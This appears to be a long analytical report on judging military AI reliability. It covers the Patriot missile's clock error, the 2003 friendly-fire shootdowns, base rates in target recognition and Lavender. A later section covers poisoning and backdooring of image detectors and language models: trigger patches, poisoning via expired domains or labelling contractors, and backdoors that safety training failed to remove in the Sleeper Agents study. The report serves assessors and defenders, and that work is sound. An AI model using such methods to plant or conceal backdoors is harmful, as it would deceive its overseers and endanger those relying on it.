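To turn the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article in the newsletter *SIAM News*, worked out what remains after cutting the fraction off at 23 binary digits:

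$$0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})$$

The relative error, 2⁻²⁰, is about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 ticks:

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
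|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion. Patriot officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours.

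This account still leaves a puzzle, which Skeel noticed. Tracking depends on the time *between* two radar pulses, and if both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is harmless. He learned that programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they had not inserted it in all of them. Write *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the true times of the two pulses, and ε for 2⁻²⁰. If the old routine converts the first time and the new routine the second, the computed interval is

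$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon\, t_1$$

The last term grows with the time since the computer started, reaching the 0.343 seconds given above after 100 hours. A partial improvement had made an old, harmless inaccuracy dangerous. An assessor should therefore ask for a full retest after every software change, including changes meant to increase accuracy.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate on Patriots in Israel had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the Army could have calculated from this that the system would fail at around 20 hours, but nobody did. Officials assumed that no other users ran their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many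 hours that meant. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, switching the system off and on every few hours would have reset the clock, though each restart would have meant 60 to 90 seconds without cover.

US commanders had portable data recorders but decided against using them because they feared the recorders might shut the Patriot down. That was a reasonable worry in a war, but the decision left the Army dependent on Israeli measurements of its own weapon. The Patriot's overall record against Scuds is also uncertain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70% of Scuds. With a perfect clock, the battery could have tracked the Scud at Dhahran but might not have destroyed it.

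### The 2003 shootdowns

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 22 March 2003 they hit a British Tornado with a crew of two as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The Register (2004) records that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit the F/A-18C of US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White as it returned to an aircraft carrier. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and hurt nobody, according to the U.S. Army.

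The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software used flight profile and other characteristics, and that its criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have. The overly broad label was part of a set of hand-written rules and involved no machine learning.

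Another of the characteristics was the lack of a reply to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which a radio signal queries an aircraft and friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew could not know that they needed to follow the procedures for flying without it. IFF also had an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The battery crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

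*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) called a broken transponder an unlikely explanation because there had been three incidents. The British inquiry later found that kind of fault in one of them. The article also quotes the physicist Theodore Postol, who made the better point that there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft because the Iraqi air force was grounded.

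Postol's remark is about base rates. According to a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If IFF failed on 1% of sorties (an invented rate, since the real one is not public), 410 friendly flights would not have answered IFF, so about 98% of the objects that did not answer would have been friendly. Speed and flight path should distinguish most aircraft from missiles, but they do so less reliably when the classification criteria are broad.

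The board called the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown it, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the practice of running the system largely automatically and training crews to trust the software, which made sense against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the actual war. The board favoured giving operators more control. That would help only if operators also had better information, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide, working from a symbol on a screen with almost no view of the surrounding airspace.

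The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. Anyone who wants fewer false alarms therefore has to ask how many more missiles the system would miss. In the Tornado's case the increase looks small, because tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles need not have affected the criteria for ballistic missiles.

### How far the "known unknowns" argument holds

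In *Known Unknowns* (UNIDIR, 2021), Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Battlefields vary more than any data sample developers can build and test on, so some inputs will always be new.

The claim of inevitability is sound, and it needs only arithmetic. If a system makes a fatal error once in 10,000 flights, the chance of at least one such error in 41,000 flights is

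$$1 - 0.9999^{41{,}000} \approx 98\%$$

Individual failures are unpredictable in the sense that nobody can say on which flight one will occur. Their number can still be predicted, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn next year without knowing the addresses.

The argument is weaker if it means that nobody can foresee what kind of failure will occur. Before Dhahran, the Army had a measurement of the error that caused the disaster. Before the 2003 shootdowns, exercises had repeatedly exposed the faults in IFF. In both cases people knew of the weakness and underestimated it. The Patriot cases also count against the idea that autonomous systems are uniquely unpredictable. They involved a clock conversion and a set of fixed rules, but the way these combined with other faults was as hard to foresee as anything in a neural network.

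Self-driving cars offer better evidence for the stronger claim. Cummings sorted their 2023 crashes in California into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for a nonexistent obstacle and was hit from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% involved missed detections, and 7% involved planning mistakes. Developers had anticipated only the last two groups, so by her count 83% of the crashes were of kinds that emerged after the cars were on the road.

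That percentage is uncertain because Cummings infers the false detections from rear-end collisions. About 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of these crashes may have had ordinary causes. She also writes that researchers had long known that the cars' sensors and software could detect obstacles that were not there. It seems that the developers had not planned for the scale of this known problem, which makes the case more like Dhahran than an unforeseeable event.

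An assessor can use a modified form of the argument, in which some kinds of failure are new but more are familiar ones that somebody measured, reported or wrote a paper about and nobody acted on. The familiar failures are easier to find, by reading exercise reports, fault logs and accounts from other countries that use the same equipment. For new failures, there are only general protections, such as a delay before firing or a second source of information.

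The distinction also matters for blame. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox: it may be impossible to hold anybody responsible for a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet the fact that all autonomous systems fail may be a reason to anticipate harm. If most failures are of known kinds, fewer people can avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody could have anticipated the specific fault.

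### What recognition models have scored

Few armed forces publish accuracy figures for their recognition models. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, gives the best-known comparison between people and Maven, the US platform. People in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow.

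These figures are dated, since developers have had more than two years to improve the models. No newer public comparison seems to exist, although far more people now use Maven. The figures give the share of tanks that the model identified but no false positive rate, so they do not show how often it mistook other objects, such as tractors, for tanks. The article also gave no figure for human analysts' accuracy in snow. Analysts presumably do worse in snow too, and without their score nobody can tell how much of the model's drop came from distribution shift and how much from snow covering the tanks.

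Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One in December 2021 that an experimental US Air Force model had been used to detect a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. Staff then used it to detect several missiles in images from another sensor, taken from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson estimated that the model was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

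An inaccurate model does limited damage if it reports low confidence, because analysts know to look again. This model's high confidence would have discouraged them from rechecking the images it got wrong. The images had also changed only modestly by wartime standards, with a different camera angle and more than one missile in view. Simpson's figures were a rough spoken estimate, and Tucker's article contains no test data, so it is clearer that the gap existed than how large it was.

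Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented a video of an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science noticed that in the video the algorithm marked a tree and a man walking in a car park as identical targets.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good model can produce mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles in and around a town, and 100 of them are military. A recognition model that detects 90% of the military vehicles and has a false positive rate of 5% would correctly flag 90 military vehicles and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. About 15% of its 585 flags would be correct.

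If the weather changes or the unit moves to another region, the model's detection rate might fall to 60% and its false positive rate might rise to 10%. It would then flag 60 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, so about 6% of the flags would be correct.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 495 | 990 |
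| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 6% |
| Share of all 10,000 vehicles classified correctly | 95% | 90% |

In general, let π be the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A supplier is most likely to advertise accuracy, the last row of the table. Accuracy drops by only five points, while the share of flags that are correct falls by nearly two thirds. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these vehicles correctly. An assessor should refuse a single accuracy figure and ask for the detection rate, the false positive rate and the expected share of real targets where the model will operate.

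A second check makes the flags much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the 585 flags from before the shift go through an independent check with the same two rates, about 81 military and 25 civilian vehicles remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags are right. If the second check is the same model looking at another frame of the same video, it will repeat many of the first check's mistakes, and most of that gain disappears.

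### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

All these calculations assume that somebody knows which vehicles are truly military. With people, the correct label can be in dispute. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the system scored nearly everybody in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

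According to the officers, staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists. The officers said they often spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The reported 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Applied to 37,000 people, it means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Because Gaza has more than two million people, the false positive rate would be below 0.2%, a figure that a supplier could truthfully quote and that would sound excellent. If staff checked a sample of 300 people, the true share of wrong flags could plausibly lie between about 7% and 13%.

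A larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so it paid rescue workers and police officers as well as fighters, and affiliation with Hamas does not in itself make a person a lawful target. A model trained on civil defence workers would tend to mark people whose phone use resembled theirs. If the staff who checked the sample applied the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result, and the share of marked people who were not fighters would have been higher than 10%.

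The Israeli military rejects this account. It told *The Guardian*, which published a parallel story, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

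The two accounts disagree on what the software does and on how officers used it. The statement does not settle how officers used it, because they could spend 20 seconds on an independent examination even when a directive requires one. The officers' testimony is anonymous, though six people described the practice, and the underlying sample has never been made public. Outsiders should therefore treat 10% as a figure reported from inside the military, based on a definition they cannot check. An assessor of any comparable system should read the definition first, then give two groups of analysts the same 100 cases, without the model's score, and see how often they agree on who counts as an operative. If they disagree on 15 cases, a claimed error rate of 10% has little meaning.

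### Choosing the tests

Developers usually test a model on stored examples that they kept out of training. This is cheap and repeatable, and it allows the thousands of trials needed to show that failures are rare. If a system passes *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So 300 field runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs, and hardly any army will carry out that many with real vehicles.

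Stored examples come from the past and can reveal only the failures that their collectors thought to include. Cummings argues that no data-driven system can mature through simulation alone, and that countries should build physical test ranges and share the cost. Her crash data supports physical testing, since the two largest groups of failures emerged only on real roads. It also suggests that a test range will not be enough, because a range is also a controlled environment, and companies had tested those cars extensively before the crashes.

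Testers should use stored data to estimate error rates for known conditions, and field trials to find conditions that nobody thought of. Each new condition found in the field should then be added to the stored set. The Patriot's history suggests that trials should use the complete system, not just the model. In the early 1990s GAO criticised the Pentagon for testing software against inaccurate models and omitting whole-system tests. The Patriot office did run an endurance test after Dhahran to look for other problems with long running times.

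Results need to be broken down by condition. If 95% of the pictures in a test set are clear and 5% show snow, a model that scores 60% on the clear pictures and 30% on the snowy ones averages 58.5%, close to its score in clear weather. A buyer who sees only the average won't find out how much worse the model does in snow until it is used there.

A calibration check compares a model's confidence with its results. The tester collects outputs with a stated confidence of, say, 90%, has people establish what the pictures really show, and counts how many outputs were right. For a full picture the tester sorts all *N* outputs into bands by confidence and calculates

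$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where *n*_b is the number of outputs in band *b*. Gross overconfidence shows up quickly. In a sample of 20 outputs at 90% confidence, about 18 should be right. A model like the Air Force's would get about 5. Staff could run such a check within hours of arriving in a new area, provided that they have some other way to establish the truth. The result holds only for those conditions, so they would have to repeat it when the season, the sensor or the camera angle changes.

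A well-calibrated model can still be unsafe to use. If it gives every flag a confidence of 15%, about 85% of its flags will be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the flags are used. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that reliability is relative to a use and a user, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is reliable in general. The vehicle model above could reasonably be used to choose where a drone looks again, but firing on its flags alone would be reckless.

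Whether a model is accurate enough depends as much on where it is used as on what it is used for. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, as they might be around an armoured division in open desert, the same model with 90% detection and 5% false positives would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. Approval to use the model in the desert should therefore not carry over to the town.

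A written limit should therefore name the sensor, the viewing angles, the terrain and seasons covered by testing, the lowest acceptable share of real targets, and the date of the last check. It should also give numbers a tired crew can apply. The Army's message of 21 February 1991 warned of very long run times. "Restart every 8 hours" would have been just as short, and the Israeli data already justified it.

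## Looking for poisoned training data

A recognition model can pass accuracy tests in snow, fog and desert and still fail on one kind of vehicle because somebody altered its training data. Ordinary tests tend to miss this, so an assessor also has to check the training data, its source and the finished model.

### How altered examples change a model

During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The program doesn't check whether a label is true or a detail is relevant, so any pattern that helps predict the labels can end up in the weights.

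The simplest attack changes labels. If somebody relabels a fifth of the pictures of rocket launchers as lorries, the model will confuse the two more often, including on ordinary test pictures, so the attack is fairly easy to notice.

An attacker can instead keep the labels correct and change the pictures slightly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Poison Frogs, in which no single altered example looked suspicious. In attacks of this type, tiny changes to a picture of a lorry make the model process it almost as if it were a particular picture of a launcher. A person still sees a lorry, and the label "lorry" is still correct. Training on that example teaches the model to classify the launcher as a lorry too.

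A backdoor makes a model give a false answer when its input contains a particular trigger. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model learns to recognise stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square, so a test on ordinary stop signs doesn't reveal the backdoor. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, describes how a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could learn to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

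The trigger can be an everyday object, and the attacker then only has to mislabel pictures that already contain it. But such triggers may be less reliable. Reese and colleagues report on a competition that used one image classifier with 16 backdoors. Pasted-on patches, such as a green star, worked in 92% to 98% of attempts, while natural objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, worked in only 18% to 43%.

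In all these attacks, the attacker faces a constrained optimisation problem. Let *k* be the number of training items the attacker can add or change, and *P* the changes actually made. Let *m*₀ be the model that clean data would have produced, and *m*_P the model trained with the changes. Let *A* be the inputs on which the attacker wants a failure, such as pictures of vehicles with the trigger, and *t* the answer the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for

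$$\max_{|P|\le k}\ \Pr_{x\sim A}\big[m_P(x)=t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{average}}(m_P)\le R_{\text{average}}(m_0)+\delta$$

The attacker chooses at most *k* changes so that the model gives the wanted answer as often as possible on the selected inputs, while its ordinary error rate rises by no more than δ, the largest increase that testers would overlook. The probability on the left is the attack success rate. A defender can reduce *k* by limiting who can add data, and reduce δ by testing more carefully on correctly labelled examples.

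### Where outsiders can reach the data

Few armed forces can build a recognition model entirely from their own pictures. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, write in *AutoDetect* (2025) that doing without open datasets and pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

Open datasets are vulnerable to poisoning because nobody controls all the sites that host them. The images in a large collection may be spread across many web domains, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired domain and serve altered images to the next developer who downloads the set.

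A pretrained model can contain anything its makers, or an intruder, put into it. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack on image classifiers, showed that a backdoor could survive when developers adapted the model to a new task. Somebody with access to the weights can also edit them directly, which leaves no poisoned examples to find. Security researchers at Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models.

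Military users of commercial language models also normally have to trust the developer's account of the training data. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) cites military and industry sources who said that Maven's operator interface relies on Anthropic's Claude. Nothing suggests that anybody has poisoned Claude. An attacker could also poison the documents that a language model retrieves during use, which are separate from its training data.

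Contractors who label data have legitimate access to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary could infiltrate the outside workforce that supplies examples for fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to its task). They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of tampering with the public web.

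An opponent can also influence training pictures without touching a computer, by arranging what a drone will photograph. Liezenga and colleagues mention physical patches on buildings and vehicles. The opponent may not need to control the labels, since models can learn misleading shortcuts even from correctly labelled pictures, such as associating cows with grass. If a conspicuous marking appears on every supply lorry in the pictures and on no launcher, the model may learn to classify vehicles with that marking as lorries. This attack is possible but has not been demonstrated. An assessor can look for it by counting how often each marking appears on each class of vehicle.

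### The Dutch test on military vehicles

The TNO researchers tested whether a published attack would work on military images. They collected 1,456 images from public online sources. The images contained 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They then trained two object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, starting from versions already trained on other images.

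Their attack was a version of BadDet. They blended a coloured square, between 10 and 50 pixels across, into the corner of a chosen share of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then put the square on every test image and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a military truck. They also measured each detector's F1 score on clean images. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real objects that the detector finds.

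The table gives the patch size with the highest attack success for each detector and poisoning rate. The researchers tried the 20% rate only on YOLOv10.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Highest attack success | Patch width (pixels) | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | | | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | | | 94.9 |
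| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 | 69.1 |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and only after the researchers had poisoned 40% of the images. By then YOLOv3 had lost almost 23 points of ordinary performance, which a buyer with a correctly labelled test set would notice. The attacker had therefore exceeded the formula's δ. Anyone who looked through the training images might also notice how many labels were wrong.

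Another reason Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical is that they found no consistent relation between patch size and success. With 30% of the images poisoned, a 10-pixel patch fooled YOLOv10 in 39.4% of cases, but a 15-pixel patch in only 19.0%. An attacker would need trial and error to find the right size, and an outsider presumably could not experiment on the victim's model.

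It is also unclear how much the patch contributed. In many cases, the detectors misclassified clean images as military trucks at least as often as patched ones. They may have learned from the mislabelled images that many different things are military trucks. If so, much of the 52.2% came from general damage rather than a backdoor that the attacker could switch on at will.

These results offer some reassurance about one attack, but they don't show that recognition models are safe in general. The original BadDet experiments reached 75.7% on a different set of pictures with 30% poisoned. TNO's collection was small and mostly showed views from the ground, while many military users need views from the air. The researchers also added the square digitally. A printed square seen through dust from an odd angle would probably work less well, but this test did not cover that. The researchers warn that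 stealthier attacks, which need fewer altered images and keep the labels correct, already exist for simpler image classifiers and might be adapted to object detectors.

### What AutoDetect can find

The same researchers built AutoDetect to find patched images before training starts. It uses an *autoencoder*, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every small square of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with errors in a set of known clean images.

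AutoDetect achieved an AUROC of 0.941 on the military images. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. PAD, an existing tool for locating patches, scored 0.902 on the same images, and a method from factory inspection scored 0.538.

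The share of poisoned images that AutoDetect finds depends on the threshold for flagging, and the share of its flags that are right also depends on how many images are poisoned. Neither share can be read from its AUROC of 0.941. Half of the test images were poisoned, but a careful attacker would poison far fewer if a small number were enough.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can catch roughly 86% of poisoned images while wrongly flagging 14% of clean ones. If 40,000 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, about 80% of its flags are correct. If only 250 are poisoned, it catches 215 of them but also flags about 14,000 clean images, so only 1.5% of its flags are correct. Checking all those flags by hand would take weeks. The developer could instead discard every flagged image, which would remove about 14% of the data and leave only 35 poisoned images. That may be acceptable if clean images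 are plentiful, but military images usually aren't.

Detection also depends on patch size. The version that scored 0.941 examined 25-pixel squares and was tuned to patches of that size. It barely detected patches of 10 or 15 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can affect a model enough to matter, yet a 10-pixel patch had the highest success against YOLOv10 at the 30% rate. It is uncertain how much the patch itself contributed to that result, so the result does not refute them, but it is a reason not to dismiss small patches.

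AutoDetect also depends on a clean reference set. The researchers used 99 images, few enough for a person to check by hand. They did not test whether removing the flagged images would have protected the detectors. Because AutoDetect looks for visible patches, it would probably miss falsely labelled images without a patch, subtle changes spread across a picture, and natural objects used as triggers.

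### A required share and a required count

In October 2025, the month after the TNO study, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published results that seemed to conflict with it. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Counting repeated runs, they trained 72 models.

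With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. Extra clean text did not dilute the effect. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

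They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their general abilities hardly changed. Unlike TNO's attack, this one stayed within δ.

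An assessor needs to know whether an attack requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of items. The table compares a required share of 40% with a required count of 250 items.

| | Attack needs 40% of items | Attack needs 250 items |
|---|---|---|
| Items to alter in a set of 100,000 | 40,000 | 250 |
| Items to alter in a set of 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 250 |
| Chance that 100 items drawn from the 100,000 include an altered one | Almost 100% | 22% |
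| Chance that 1,000 items drawn from the 100,000 include an altered one | Almost 100% | 92% |
| Could one contractor who labels 1,000 items do it alone? | No | Yes |

Collecting more data is a defence against an attack that must poison a fixed share of the training data, but if the attack needs only a fixed number of items, more data gives the attacker more places to insert the same 250 items and makes each one harder to find. A reviewer who sees a poisoned item must also recognise it as poisoned, so the percentages in the table are upper limits.

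The two studies are compatible. TNO used one small dataset, so the share and the number of poisoned images rose together. The dataset had 1,456 images, so 20% was at most about 290 images and 40% at most about 580, which is the same order of magnitude as Souly's 250 documents. The Dutch result therefore does not show that an attacker would need to alter 40,000 images in a set of 100,000. A few hundred might be enough, or the attack might fail altogether.

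The tasks differed too. Souly's language models learned to respond to a rare, distinctive phrase, whereas TNO's detectors had to learn that a small square overrides the appearance of a whole vehicle, from images that also contained plenty of misleading detail. To find out which rule applies to military recognition models, somebody would have to put the same number of poisoned images into datasets of different sizes, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, and compare the results. Until then, an assessor should plan for the more dangerous possibility, that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough whatever the size of the dataset.

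Souly's study shows that planting a backdoor can take very little data, but the backdoors it tested only made models produce gibberish or switch languages. A backdoor with a more complex effect, such as making a model subtly misjudge intelligence reports, might need more examples. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product, so they may not work in a model that an army buys.

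### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, which also narrows down what the later ones have to cover.

The assessor first checks **provenance** by listing every dataset, pretrained model and labelling contractor, and asking who could change each one and when. Developers should store a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. If a picture downloaded again from an open dataset no longer matches its hash, somebody has replaced or edited it. Comparing hashes cannot reveal a file that was poisoned before its hash was computed, or a genuine photograph of a scene that an opponent arranged.

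**Screening** checks the data itself. Tools such as AutoDetect can search for patches, and people can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. The relabelling results should then be grouped by contractor. Suppose 100 contractors each labelled 1,000 items, one of them deliberately mislabelled 250, and the honest contractors got 2% wrong. A check of 2,000 random items would find about 45 errors, which would not look suspicious because honest mistakes alone would produce about 40. But the 5 deliberate errors would all be among the 20 or so items from one contractor, where an honest person would average less than one error. An attacker who spread the false labels across several accounts would be harder to catch.

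**Model inspection** is used when the training data is unavailable or has passed the earlier checks. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, concentrated on this problem because many organisations receive a finished model and never see its training data. NIST and its partners gave research teams clean and backdoored models, then scored how well the teams' detectors told the two apart on a hidden test set.

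The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models and when clean and backdoored models are available for comparison. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. It sometimes produces a trigger that a person can recognise. In the 16-backdoor competition, 92% of survey participants could pick out a clownfish patch from eight options using one team's recovered images, but only 3% recognised an apple.

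The detectors did less well outside the conditions their teams had tuned them for. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and even changes in how a model had been trained could make detection less accurate. In one round on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time (an AUROC of 1). When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, performance dropped only slightly with less reliable triggers. Still, an attacker with many chances to use a trigger could accept a lower success rate in exchange for a backdoor that is harder to detect.

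Clean models also caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues attribute these to "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops on its own by learning a misleading shortcut. A flag is therefore not proof of sabotage, but the model still needs attention because an opponent who discovers the shortcut can exploit it as if somebody had planted it.

TrojAI's tools are useful for examining small models, particularly when assessors combine detectors from different teams, which worked better than combining detectors from a single team. They are much less useful for the largest language models. Reese and colleagues list models above about seven billion parameters among the areas the programme did not cover, and describe large language models as a "security crisis". If a model is much larger than those tested, a clean result from one of these detectors should lower an assessor's suspicion only a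 little.

**Retraining from a trusted copy** is the last step, used when the other checks leave serious doubt. TrojAI tested ways to repair a model, including further training and removing parts of the network. Several reduced the effect of backdoors, but none could guarantee that a model was clean. In Souly's experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a speed that varied widely with how the researchers had inserted it. In *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues also cite, standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models and sometimes left them better hidden.

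Discarding the suspect model and training a new one is safer. This works only if the developer kept a copy of the data from before the suspected tampering, stored where the intruder could not edit it. The starting model must also be trustworthy, or the new model may inherit the old backdoor. An army that rents a commercial language model cannot do any of this itself, so its contract should specify what records the supplier keeps and what happens if the army suspects poisoning.

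All four checks concentrate on the data and the model, but an attacker's trigger would have to work on a complete weapon in the field. SABER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is meant to test this by having red teams, which play the adversary, attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones under realistic conditions. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work in this area had been "overly focused on the model" and should include sensors, data links and the data pipeline.

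SABER has no published results yet that would help an assessor. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme, which is evidently still under way. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced that it had won a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests.

### Known cases and the proposal to poison adversaries

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the poisoning of a military model in service. DARPA's *SABER* programme page says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Their January 2026 report concludes that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild".

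People have attacked AI development in cruder ways than poisoning training data. Reese and colleagues mention models in public repositories that contained malicious code, and an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who allegedly sabotaged model training. No military case of poisoning has been confirmed, but cases could have gone undetected or unreported, since backdoors can lie dormant and an army that found one would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

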